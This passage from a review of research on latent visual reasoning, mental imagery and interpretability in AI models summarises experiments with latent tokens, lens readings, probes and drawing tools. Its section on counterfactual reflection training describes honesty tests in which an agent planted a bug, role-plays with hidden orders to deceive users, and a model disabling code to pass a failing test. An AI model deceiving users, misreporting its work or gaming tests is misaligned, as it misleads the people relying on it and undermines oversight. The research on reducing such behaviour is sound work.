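The vectors that models generate tend to be nearly the same for every question. Viveiros and colleagues found that LanteRn's vectors for different VisCoT questions had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 for the ideal vectors. When they ranked the ideal vectors by similarity to those a model had generated, the correct match was in the top ten in at most 10% of cases, compared with 3.3% by chance. Small errors seem to build up as the model uses each vector to generate the next.

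Two other systems may be less affected by this. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) reports that its early and late vectors differ from each other and respond to the parts of the image relevant to the question. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found in 24 examples that its visual tokens changed less when the image was slightly altered than when it was replaced. Both results concern whether the tokens contain information about the image, not whether the model uses it.

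Describing helper images in words may work better. Li and colleagues converted Monet's training data into text describing what each helper image adds, such as the details visible in a close-up. A model trained on these descriptions beat Monet by 4.0 points on HRBench-8K, a set of questions about very large images, and by 4.9 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

### The markers without the vectors

If the contents of the vectors matter so little, something else must explain why systems with latent tokens sometimes do better. Guo and colleagues looked for the explanation in MVH, which they had designed to give the vectors a good chance of being useful. Its target vectors cover the whole image, nine of its regions and ten details relevant to the question. Even so, replacing the vectors with zeros, random numbers or a fixed vector changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points in every version of MVH,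 ILVR and Monet they tested.

They then took the questions that a model got right with latent tokens but wrong without them. When they kept the start and end markers but put nothing between them, the model still got 78% to 100% of these questions right in most versions of MVH and ILVR. One version of Monet was an exception. These are percentages of those questions, not of the net gain in accuracy, and some versions had few such questions.

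The markers may work as a signal to process the image differently. When Guo and colleagues set the markers' vectors to zero, accuracy fell by 59 points for the first-stage version of MVH and by 65 points for the first-stage version of ILVR. Both models got stuck generating one block of latent tokens after another. But the same change lowered accuracy by at most 2 points for Monet and the later version of ILVR, so the markers can't explain the gains in every system.

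MVH and ILVR also attended to smaller parts of the image while generating latent tokens than while answering. Guo and colleagues copied this attention pattern into other runs to see whether it helped. It affected the answers, but it was not reliably better than equally narrow attention to random parts of the image.

### When the vectors are the only reasoning

UniVLR is the main counterexample. In the other systems, the model also writes out its reasoning in words, which could make the vectors unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues draw the written reasoning and the helper images on one canvas and train the model to generate vectors for the whole canvas. At test time, the model generates 12 vectors and then answers without written reasoning. UniVLR beat the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 2.8 to 5.3 points on four sets of questions.

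Jiang and colleagues altered the vectors by setting them to zero, adding noise, or repeating the first one throughout. All three changes lowered accuracy on HRBench. For example, zeroing the vectors reduced accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2% on questions about several objects, and repeating the first vector reduced it from 78.8% to 73.0% on questions about single objects. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the vectors contain information needed for the answer.

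But replacing the vectors with zeros, or with twelve copies of one vector, could cause mistakes just by putting the model in an unnatural state, even if the model doesn't use what the vectors contain. Park and colleagues tested UniVLR with more realistic replacements, which were vectors from a blank image, vectors from an example with a different answer, and noise of the same size as the original vectors. None changed accuracy by more than 0.5 points. The two groups used different sets of questions, so their results may not conflict, but Park and colleagues' test is better evidence about whether the model uses the vectors' content. It suggests that UniVLR, too, mostly answers from the original image.

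Park and colleagues then built CVRR, a system that starts from the activations at the words of the question. It takes these from a layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B where they already contain information from the image. One layer then updates the activations several times, rereading the image each time. Finally, the system discards everything else that came from the image, so the remaining layers have to answer from the updated activations.

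CVRR got 81.2% of V* questions right, compared with 79.6% for the original model. LVR, Monet and other systems got less than 40% right when Park and colleagues retrained them without access to the image at the answering stage. Training CVRR without the repeated rereading lowered its accuracy on V* by 12 points.

In another experiment, they took the activations at the question's words from the middle of the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B and passed only these to its remaining layers. The model was 75.4% accurate, almost the same as when those layers also received the activations for the image (75.9%). When it had processed the question without the image, it was 35.6% accurate. This suggests that ordinary training had already taught the model to gather nearly everything it needed from the image in the question's activations by the middle of the network. The answer may not be easy to decode from them,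 however, because the experiment used the rest of a large network to decode it, not a linear probe.

### How training on images affects reasoning about text

Training on images might also change how a model represents problems that contain no images. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* tested this in ten models. The study took the difference between each model's average vectors for text and for images, which gives a direction that separates the two. It then removed this direction while the models answered questions in plain text.

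In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at one layer lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on questions about whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point, but raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". Removing any of 101 random directions, or directions that made up an equally large part of the activations, had no comparable effect. Removing the original direction also lowered accuracy on questions that people might answer by mental rotation or by imagining folded paper.

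Nine of the ten models showed this selective effect, but not always on the same tasks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it appeared in questions about coloured objects, while questions about following directions were almost unaffected. The researchers chose the layer, and sometimes the strength of the edit, separately for each model. They checked the chosen strengths on questions they had not used to select them.

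To find out whether training on images caused the effect, the researchers compared models with similar ones trained only on text. Intervening on one direction lowered Chameleon's score by 27.2 points, but lowered the score of LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, by only 2.0. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because separately trained networks can represent the same thing along different directions. The text-only Qwen models already showed a sizeable effect, with scores falling 18.5 to about 34 points more on spatial tasks than on logical ones. In that family, training on images seems to have strengthened an effect that training on text had already produced.

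The paper claims only that the models use representations that training on images created or strengthened, not that they form mental pictures. In BAGEL and Janus-Pro, two models that both interpret and generate images, probes could decode spatial information from the processing used for interpreting images. But removing the corresponding directions from that processing did not specifically damage spatial reasoning, while removing a single direction from the processing used for generating images did.

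### Training a model on what it would say if interrupted

Latent tokens require someone to decide what the model's internal vectors should look like. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a different method, counterfactual reflection training, which trains only the model's words and relies on that training to change its internal state. The directions that the Jacobian lens finds for words also affect a model's unspoken reasoning, so Gurnee and colleagues predicted that training a model on what it would say if interrupted would also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted.

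Researchers collected 10,000 tasks, let Claude Haiku 4.5 work on each, and stopped it at a random point to ask a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce good answers, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how its models should behave. They then trained the model to give the same answers without seeing the principles. During training, they scored only these answers, not the work that came before.

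They tested the model without interrupting it. In 27 long transcripts, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. In 100 role-plays, the instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user, such as by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Another language model scored the responses from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

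After training, the lens showed words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" more often before the model had written anything. To test whether these representations mattered, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for ethics-related words that had become more active.

| Test | Original model | Original, directions removed | Trained model | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
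| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role-plays | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

With planted bugs, removing the directions undid most of the improvement and had no effect on the original model, which is good evidence that the training worked largely through these directions. The role-play results are less clear. The trained model's score rose by 0.18, but the original model's also rose by 0.10, so part of the rise may be unrelated to what the training added.

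The interruptions may not have been essential. The training answers discussed honesty in the middle of realistic tasks, including one in which the model had disabled part of a program to get past a failing test. Training on thousands of such passages might make a model more honest however researchers presented them. Training another copy on the same passages without the unfinished tasks would help show whether the interruptions mattered.

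Researchers could try the same method on a puzzle. They could train a model to describe the current position whenever someone interrupts it. They could then use probes to check whether the position had become easier to decode in uninterrupted play, and edits to check whether the model used it to choose its moves.

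## Instructing models to visualise or hold an answer in mind

Training a model to form a particular representation takes many examples. Researchers have tested whether a sentence in the prompt can be enough, as it often is when a person is asked to bring an object or a sum to mind. An instruction to visualise can change a model's activations without changing its output. It can also lead the model to produce a drawing, as text or as an image, which the model then processes like any other input. To study the effect on activations alone, researchers fix the output, for example by making the model copy a sentence.

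### Thinking about aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told a range of Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other runs, he told them not to think about the word. To find a direction for the concept, he took a model's activation after the request "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then measured how closely the activation at each token of the sentence matched this direction.

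About two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1, the match was strong when the prompt told the model to think about aquariums and only slightly above zero when it told the model not to. The match rose sharply at some tokens, with no obvious pattern. On average, every Claude model responded differently to the two instructions, typically more so in older, less capable models. In the Claude 3 models, the concept was still present in the final layer, which determines the next token, so these models may have been closer to writing the word. In Opus 4.1, the concept had faded by that layer.

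Both instructions contain the word "aquariums", so the word alone can't explain the difference. Lindsey also checked whether any positive or negative phrase would have the same effect. Promising a reward if the model thought about aquariums worked about as well as telling it to. But the difference was much smaller or absent when the reward or punishment depended on what the user thought about, or when Lindsey just told the model that aquariums do or do not exist. Lindsey accepts that the models may represent the word because they are preparing to write about it, although it was clear from the prompts that they did not have to.

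### Arithmetic during copying

A harder test is whether the model works out something that isn't in the prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while evaluating 3² − 2. They applied the Jacobian lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". The readings began with "arithmetic" and "math", then changed to "nine", and then to "seven" in later layers. In the last few layers, they were "edly", the next token the model had to copy.

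The model must have done the arithmetic, because neither 9 nor 7 appears in the expression or the sentence. But the readings do not show where it did so. It could have worked out 9 and then 7 while reading the prompt, with attention copying each result to "ook" at the layer where that result became available.

When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, the lens showed "orange" and "lemon" at the same token, along with words for the activity itself, such as "imagine" and "imagery". The word "imagery" shows that the model represents the idea of imagining, which is different from forming an image. In a third task, the model had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" and near misses such as 39 and 41.

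Gurnee and colleagues repeated these tasks with many targets and three kinds of prompt. For fruits and sums, they counted a trial as a success if the target ranked first at any layer and any token. Even by this lenient standard, the success rate was close to zero with no instruction. The target appeared in a substantial share of trials with "think about" instructions, usually more often in larger models. It appeared much less often with "ignore" instructions, but still more often than with no instruction.

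### Does mentioning a concept have the same effect?

The prompts with no instruction also left out the target, so comparisons with them cannot show whether an instruction has any effect beyond mentioning the target. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested prompts that named the target without giving any instruction about it. In the citrus and arithmetic tasks, the target appeared in most trials, almost as often as when the prompt told the model to focus on it. Telling the model "whatever you do, do not think about" the target made little difference. The target appeared much less often than with a bare mention only when the prompt described it as irrelevant to the task.

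This reduction is the best evidence of control, because priming by the word would cause an increase. The results also mean that the model may not need an instruction to work out 3² − 2. It may evaluate any short arithmetic expression it reads.

Priming has a large effect in smaller open models too. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained linear probes to detect 17 kinds of concept in Llama-3.1-8B. (The title refers to an experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found it hard to stop.) The probes detected a forbidden concept much more strongly than one the prompt left out, and almost as strongly as one it mentioned freely. But this result comes from averaging activations over every token, including those that name the forbidden concept. When the probes used only the last token's activations, the effect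 was smaller, peaked in the third layer and then faded. The tests on Claude avoid this problem by measuring the concept at copied words unrelated to it.

A forbidden concept may stay active partly because the model uses it to avoid the word. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept without naming it. For example, one implied France by describing a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from layers 38 to 54 (on their scale of 0 to 100) hardly affected how well the model named France. But when the task was to name a different country, the same edit made it answer "France" about five times as often. Removing the direction for some other country had a much smaller effect. This experiment tested avoiding a word in the answer, so the explanation may not apply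 to instructions about what to think.

### What the model holds

Sonnet 4.5 can follow two silent instructions at once, but a calculation interferes with other content. When the model had to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals, words for the two often appeared at the same token, about as often as expected by chance. A concept and the answer to a sum appeared together less often than chance. At tokens where one appeared, the other also appeared 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled control. Combining the tasks affected the sum more than the concept. The sum's answer reached the top five words somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the only task.

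When a model copies a sentence while holding an answer in mind, its output doesn't show whether it can use that answer. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered, and replacing the representation of "Soccer" with that of "Rugby" throughout the prompt changed the answer to "Rugby". Across 14 such categories, swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The model therefore uses this representation when it reports its choice.

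But a reading taken just before an answer may show only the next word, as Han and colleagues found for models that discuss several candidates. A smaller test avoids this problem by taking the reading earlier. In seven prompts that asked the model to choose something and keep it secret, the lens already ranked the model's eventual answer at or near the top while the model was processing the request.

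Telling a model to imagine that a text has some property can add a label for that property without changing how the model represents the text. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. They measured the strength of "python" in the lens and the output of a linear probe that separates real Python from other code. They removed the lens directions from the probe so that it would not just detect the word. They ran the same test for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The instruction typically raised the lens measurement by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations.

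### Imagining one object while describing another

Models that accept images offer a closer parallel to human imagery. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B a picture of an object, such as a dog, and had it write "This is a photo of a dog." They told it either to imagine or not to think about a different object, such as a castle, while writing the sentence. In a third condition, they mentioned no other object.

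The study measured the imagined object along two directions. The first came from text about the object. The second came from averaging the activations at the tokens of a picture of the object, then subtracting the average over pictures of all 150 objects in the study.

| Direction | Layers (of 62) | Objects more strongly represented with "imagine" than with "do not think about" (%) |
|---|---|---|
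| From text | 37–61 | 95–99 |
| From pictures | 37–53 | 85–93 |

For an unrelated object, the figure was between 35% and 59%, with no consistent advantage for either instruction.

The direction taken from pictures is an average over all 256 image tokens, so it contains no information about where anything is. By these layers, the model also represents pictures and words more similarly than it did earlier. A picture direction was closest to the text direction for the same object in only 4% of cases at layer 13, but in 33% at layer 37 and 67% at layer 53. A rise along the picture direction is therefore not clear evidence of a mental picture, because the instruction could have strengthened the general concept of a castle without adding anything visual.

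The prompts also came after the picture, and later tokens in a language model cannot affect earlier ones, so the instruction could not have changed the picture's tokens. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues changed those tokens directly by adding the picture direction for an object, at layer 21, to photographs that did not contain it. Gemma then mentioned the object in 87% of its captions.

What a model represents about a picture can also depend on the question it is asked. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) adapted the Jacobian lens to models that handle images, and found that different concepts became readable depending on whether the question was about, for example, an object or its colour. Editing these concepts could change the answers to questions that required several steps of reasoning. Their lens can also show which object or colour is in each patch of a picture.

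This suggests a test for a spatial mental picture. Researchers could tell a model to imagine a red apple in the top left corner and then give it a blank image. If "apple" and "red" became readable only at the patches in that corner, and moved when the instruction named a different position, the representation would have a layout. Existing experiments show that an instruction can make a concept or the result of a calculation readable while the model writes something else, but they give no evidence that the model arranges it like a picture. Although its title suggests mental pictures, *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), a study of imagined letters, uses "visual" for processing associated with vision, whether or not it is pictorial.

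### Drawing with text

A model that draws its intermediate steps doesn't have to hold them all in its activations. *Mind's Eye of LLMs* (2024) introduced visualization-of-thought prompting, which tells a language model to draw the current state of a problem as text after each step. In number scrabble, for example, the model could write out the magic square after Alice takes 5, Bob takes 9 and Alice takes 4:

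| A | B | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 |

Before the next move, the model can read who holds each number instead of working it out again from the list of moves. The original study tested GPT-4 on following directions, finding routes on a map and fitting tiles into a space. The method outperformed other ways of prompting GPT-4, as well as models that could process images.

But a language model receives a text drawing one row after another, so squares that a person sees next to each other in a column are separated in the model's input. If every square and line break is a token, the 3 comes four tokens after the A above it, and on an eight-by-eight board the distance is nine. The drawing helps only if the model has learned to work out which tokens form a column. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) found that language models often failed at this. In Connect Four, they made mistakes both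 in reading the board and in applying the rule that discs fall to the lowest free space.

### Drawing with images

Other systems draw real images. *Spatial Latent Reasoning for Embodied Reference Understanding* (2026) describes Visual Sketchpad, which lets models draw and use visual tools, and DeepEyes, which trains a model to use image tools. Researchers can see these drawings, unlike latent visual tokens, and check whether they are correct.

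A correct drawing can help a model a great deal. *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (2025) tested models on 546 problems that people would normally solve by sketching. Giving the models correct intermediate pictures raised their scores by an average of 33.7% in relative terms, for example from 30% to about 40%. But the models did not have to make these pictures themselves.

In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models using drawings that the models had planned. A model described each change to the image, such as an extra line in a geometry diagram, and a separate program made the change and showed the model the result. The test's 1,200 problems excluded any that another model could usually solve from a written description of the image. The researchers also had models plan drawings that were never made, and showed models plausible but wrong drawings.

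| Model | Text reasoning only (%) | Drawings planned but not made (%) | Drawings shown (%) | Wrong drawings shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Showing the models their drawings lowered accuracy compared with text reasoning for three models and raised it by only 0.3 points for the fourth. The largest fall was in geometry, where GPT-5.5 scored 81% with text reasoning, 60% when it planned drawings and 46% when it saw them. The models usually chose something relevant to draw, but the program often drew it inaccurately. The answers still depended on the drawings, since wrong drawings lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on problems about three-dimensional scenes.

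Some newer models generate their own images while reasoning, starting from random noise and refining it step by step. *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026) compared three of these models across 14 model-test pairs. Answering directly, with no reasoning or drawing, worked best in nine of them. Average accuracy was 60.7% when the models always drew, and 65.1% when the researchers used ten labelled examples per pair to choose between answering directly, reasoning in text and drawing.

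The drawings did not need much detail. After eight refinement steps, a sketch already contained the finished image's plan, and later steps only improved the texture. Making several rough sketches and voting on the answer gave higher accuracy with less computation. This fits Larkin and Simon's account, in which a diagram helps by grouping related facts, whether or not it looks realistic.

### Drawing with code

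A model can also draw by writing a program. Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 200 requests for pictures. Its drawings met 83.0% of the checklist requirements when it never saw the results, and 85.6% when it could look at them and make corrections. It could therefore plan most of a picture's contents without seeing it.

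They also had the model copy 200 images in SVG, a text format that lists shapes with their positions and colours. In fresh sessions, the model then answered a question about each image. It got 74.0% right from the original images, 69.0% from the SVG code and 65.0% from the pictures the code produced. The code contains all the information in those pictures, but in a form that seems easier for the model to use. For instance, the model correctly counted four buttons from the code but saw only three in the original photograph. The gap between the code and its pictures is eight questions, so it may be due to chance.

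### Do different drawings come from one internal scene?

GPT-6 Astra's drawings of the same subject tended to look alike even when it used different tools. Zhou and colleagues suggest that they come from a shared internal scene. They write this as

I_h = D_h(z)

where z is the internal scene, h is the drawing tool, D_h is the process of drawing the scene with that tool and I_h is the resulting image.

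To compare drawings, they shrank each one to a 16-by-16 grid of light and dark areas and correlated the grids. Drawings made with different two-dimensional coding tools had an average correlation of 0.60, close to the 0.66 between two separate SVG drawings. Drawings made by moving a mouse in a paint program had a correlation of 0.56 with the others. The correlation was 0.34 for drawings made in Blender, which builds three-dimensional scenes. Drawings of different subjects had a correlation of 0.01.

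They also asked the model, in each of 16,384 separate sessions, to picture the Mona Lisa on a 128-by-128 canvas and give the colour of a single pixel. Together, the answers formed a blurry but recognisable portrait, with a pale face, dark hair and a lighter patch for the hands.

The model could produce both results without forming a scene before it draws. A model that has learned what the Mona Lisa looks like can give a plausible colour for any point on it, and it can do the same for a sunset over the sea by following the usual pattern of an orange sky above darker water. Comparing drawings of different subjects does not rule out such shared conventions. It would be better to compare the model's drawings with drawings of the same subjects by other models or by people. If those were just as similar, conventions could explain the agreement.

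In a third test, the model received a list of 7 to 14 pieces of furniture and decided for itself where to put them in a room. It then drew the view from the centre, drew a new view after each of six turns, and finally drew a floor plan. The researchers deleted different parts of the conversation along the way. The first score in the table compares the furniture in repeated views of the same wall (1 means identical), and the second is the share of pieces drawn on the same wall in the views as in the floor plan.

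| What the model still had | Same furniture in repeated views | Furniture on the right wall |
|---|---|---|
| Its earlier drawings | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| No earlier drawings | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| No earlier drawings or furniture list | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Only the list and its turns, in a new session for each view | 0.71 | 0.24 |

By chance, 31% of the furniture would be on the correct wall. Scores were low in new sessions, so conventions about furnishing rooms cannot explain the agreement in the other conditions. The model must have kept some record of its choices, but that record may not have been an internal scene. Zhou and colleagues deleted the drawings but left the model's hidden reasoning, which they could not read. That reasoning might have contained a written list of where everything was.

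Repeating the room test without hidden reasoning would show whether the model needs such a list. To test the conjecture itself, researchers would need a model whose activations they can read and edit. They could ask it to picture an apple on a table without saying where, then train a probe on its activations from before it draws to predict whether the apple will be on the left or the right. If the same probe worked whether the model was about to write SVG, use a mouse or name a pixel's colour, the position would be present in a shared form. Researchers could then edit the activations to change the position. If one edit moved the apple in every kind of drawing and left the table where it was, the model would be using a shared representation of the scene. If each tool needed a different edit, the similar drawings would more likely come from separate processes that had learned the same conventions.

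## Mental imagery tasks given to people and to models

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s over whether the brain represents an imagined scene, such as an apple on a table, as something laid out like a picture or as a description in a language-like code. Researchers have given language models some of the tests that came out of this dispute, and the results seem to conflict.

### Pictures or descriptions

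Stephen Kosslyn theorized that mental images work like pictures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Quasi-Pictorial Theory of Imagery, and its Problems* illustrates this with the question of whether a fox has pointed ears. To answer, a person uses a description of a fox in long-term memory to build a "quasi-picture" in what Kosslyn calls the visual buffer, and then inspects the ears. According to the encyclopedia article *Imagery, Mental*, Kosslyn defined scanning, zooming and similar operations as functions that a computer could perform, so the theory doesn't require an inner person to look at the picture.

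Zenon Pylyshyn argued that mental images are more like descriptions than pictures, made of symbols that state facts such as "the ears are pointed". He warned that imagining feels like looking at a picture no matter what the brain stores. *The Imagery Debate* (1994), a review of a book by the philosopher Michael Tye, counts Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, among Pylyshyn's allies.

Response times are the best-known evidence that people form mental pictures. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same three-dimensional object. The time people took rose linearly with the angle between the objects, as if they were turning one of them in their heads at a steady speed. In one of Kosslyn's experiments, people studied a map and later took longer to shift their attention between remembered places that were further apart. A stored list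 would not obviously produce this pattern, because people have no reason to list places in order of distance from the starting point.

Pylyshyn replied that people know how long it takes to look across a real map, and may reproduce the delay when asked to imagine doing it. A description could also produce such delays without that knowledge. For example, a program that stores an object as a list of coordinates and turns it five degrees at a time takes twice as long to turn it twice as far. The time depends on the process as well as the representation, as Waszek argued about diagrams.

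Aphantasia, the absence of voluntary conscious visual imagery, is a further problem for the picture theory. *Artificial Phantasia* estimates that 1% to 4% of people have it. If mental rotation requires a picture, they should fail at it. But *The Missing Root* (Magnan and Kozlowski, 2026) cites studies in which people born with aphantasia were as accurate as other people. They may form pictures unconsciously, or they may reason in words, as many of them report. Or they may lack only object imagery (such as colour and texture) and still have spatial imagery (such as position and movement). Some patients with brain damage have lost conscious images but can still reason about space. All these explanations predict correct answers, which is one reason researchers have turned to brain imaging.

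Magnan and Kozlowski applied the idea of spatial imagery without pictures to a small language model. They gave it a separate store that describes each object in a scene with 37 numbers, 5 for its position, angle and size and 32 for its outline. The model can't access the earlier text when it answers a question about the scene, so it has to use these numbers. The store keeps the facts about each object together, as a diagram does, though it isn't laid out like a picture.

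### An umbrella made from two letters

Another test is whether people can discover something new in a mental image. In 1985, Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg reported that people could not reverse ambiguous figures in their heads. Someone who imagined the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck could not then see it as a rabbit. This suggested that an image comes with a fixed interpretation, as a description does. Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989), in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, found that people could reinterpret images they had built from parts or transformed. In one problem, people imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left and attach a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella.

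The instructions never mention umbrellas, so people seem to have to inspect the finished image. Slezak questioned the study's methods in *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?*. People can also solve the problem in words. The straight side of a D is on the left, so turning the letter to the left puts that side at the bottom and the curve on top. A J is a vertical line with a hook at the bottom, so placing the turned D above it makes a dome over a hooked stick, which is the shape of an umbrella.

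In *Artificial Phantasia*, Morgan McCarty and Jorge Morales gave 60 of these problems to language models and 100 people. Twelve came from the original study. The other 48 were new, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each person was told not to draw and listened to 15 problems, so that printed letters would not influence what they imagined. Another 376 people rated how well each answer described a picture of the finished figure, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The raters gave high marks to answers that just named the letters, such as "bd", so McCarty and Morales averaged the ratings with their own.

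| | Mean score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| OpenAI o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| OpenAI o3, generating images | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 clearly beat the human average. McCarty and Morales say o3 did too, but its lead was not significant after their correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.0067, against a threshold of 0.0028). None of the four open models they tested reached the human average.

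GPT-5's score rose with the amount of reasoning, from 2.04 at the lowest setting to 2.53, 2.97 and 3.35 at higher ones. When o3 had to generate an image at each step and use it to answer, its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77, and a higher reasoning setting no longer helped. Generating images did not significantly change the scores of two weaker models.

People and models can get similar scores while solving problems in different ways. McCarty and Morales (2026), in *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, report that people and models made very different mistakes on many of the problems. Models agreed with each other more often than people did. Both people and models sometimes got the proportions wrong, which can make a balloon with a string and a bow look like a stick person.

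### Why the answers don't reveal the format

McCarty and Morales consider three explanations for the models' success:

- The models reason with descriptions, and everything they know about shapes comes from text.
- They reason with descriptions, but training on images has also taught them facts about shapes that text rarely mentions.
- They form something like a picture and transform it.

McCarty and Morales think the models probably use descriptions rather than inner pictures. One of their arguments is that a model with inner pictures should be able to combine shapes into a new image, which image generators often do badly. But o3 drew its images with a separate tool, GPT-image-1, so mistakes in those images are poor evidence about what o3 represents internally.

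All three explanations predict the answer "umbrella" and are compatible with the benefit of longer reasoning, which could improve a description or allow more steps for updating a picture. Inaccurate drawings could mislead a model whether it uses a description or a picture. The scores of Qwen 3, which learned only from text, and Qwen 3 VL, which also learned from images, did not differ significantly, so comparing them does not show whether learning from images helps.

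The human results are also inconclusive. People who reported more vivid imagery did no better on the letter problems. Only one of the 100 participants had the lowest possible vividness score, which indicates aphantasia, and that person had the fifth-highest score on the problems.

To find out what format a model uses, researchers would have to examine its activations. For example, they could train a probe to decode which side of the D is curved after the turn, then edit that information and see whether the model still answers "umbrella". However, outside researchers can't examine the activations of the models that did best, and the open models they could study did badly.

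*A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) tested whether training on images changes how a model represents text. It compared open vision-language models from the Qwen2.5 and Mistral families with their text-only counterparts. Each model received code for drawing a set of lines, with each line's coordinates in shuffled order, and had to count the rectangles and trapeziums the lines would form. The vision-language models did much better when they were given the picture. When they had only the code, they did about as well as the text-only models, and probes recovered the number of each shape about equally well from both kinds of model.

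This is evidence that training on images doesn't automatically teach a model to visualise text. It could still have a smaller benefit in the letter problems, since a model might have learned from pictures what a D looks like on its side without being able to work out a shape from coordinates. In Chameleon-7B, a direction separating text from images also mattered for some spatial questions in plain text, so the effect of training on images may depend on the model and the question.

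Singh and colleagues also showed that a model can learn a more useful representation. They trained a copy of a vision-language model to produce, from the code alone, the activations that the original produced when it also had the image. The copy became more accurate at counting shapes from code, even though the training included no counting questions. The training also helped with drawings more complex than those in the training data.

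### Puzzles that begin with a picture

The results are worse when a puzzle begins with a picture. Sepehri, Tinaz and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperphantasia*, tested models on 1,200 puzzles of four kinds:

- Numbers: the picture shows numbered dots and the text lists which pairs to join. The lines form digits like those on a calculator.
- Outlines: the model has to identify an object from dots along its outline.
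- Triangles: part of one side is missing, and the model has to choose which of four points it leads to.
- Ball paths: the model sees part of the path of a thrown ball and has to choose where it will land.

Gemini 3 Pro is the newest model in their results, so later models may do better.

| Puzzle | Chance (%) | Gemini 3 Pro, easy / hard (%) | People, easy / hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0 | 98 / 96 | 100 / 100 |
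| Outlines | 25 | 99 / 68 | 99 / 95 |
| Triangles | 25 | 42 / 43 | 100 / 89 |
| Ball paths | 25 | 30 / 24 | 100 / 52 |

The human score for numbers is an assumption, which Sepehri and colleagues made after trying several of these puzzles themselves.

Gemini 3 Pro did best on puzzles where the text contained most of the information. Sepehri and colleagues point out that a model can solve the number puzzles by learning which lines form each digit, without imagining anything. In the triangle and ball puzzles, the text doesn't describe the positions, so the model has to judge lines and curves from the picture. Gemini 3 Pro did little or no better than chance on the ball puzzles.

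Some models could not read the numbers in the easy puzzles even when the digits were fully visible, so their failures had nothing to do with imagination. When Sepehri and colleagues drew the lines on these puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 51% to 98% and GPT-4o's from 3% to 76%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three open models still got none right.

Training can also improve scores without teaching a model to visualise. After Sepehri and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on easy triangle puzzles, it solved 95% of easy ones but only 9% of medium ones, well below chance. It had learned to choose the point closest to the visible part of the incomplete side. Training on easy and medium ball puzzles worked better, raising accuracy on hard ones from 18% to 44%, not far below the human score of 52%.

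Presenting the same puzzle as a picture and as text gives the clearest explanation for the conflicting results. *MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer et al., 2026) tested models on a version of Rush Hour, a game in which the player moves cars aside so that a red car can leave a car park. Models did much worse than people when both saw the puzzle as a picture. But when the researchers described each car's position, size and direction in text, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people did with the picture. The human scores came from only five PhD students, two of whom had helped lead the study. Even so, the models could clearly work out the moves once they had the positions as numbers.

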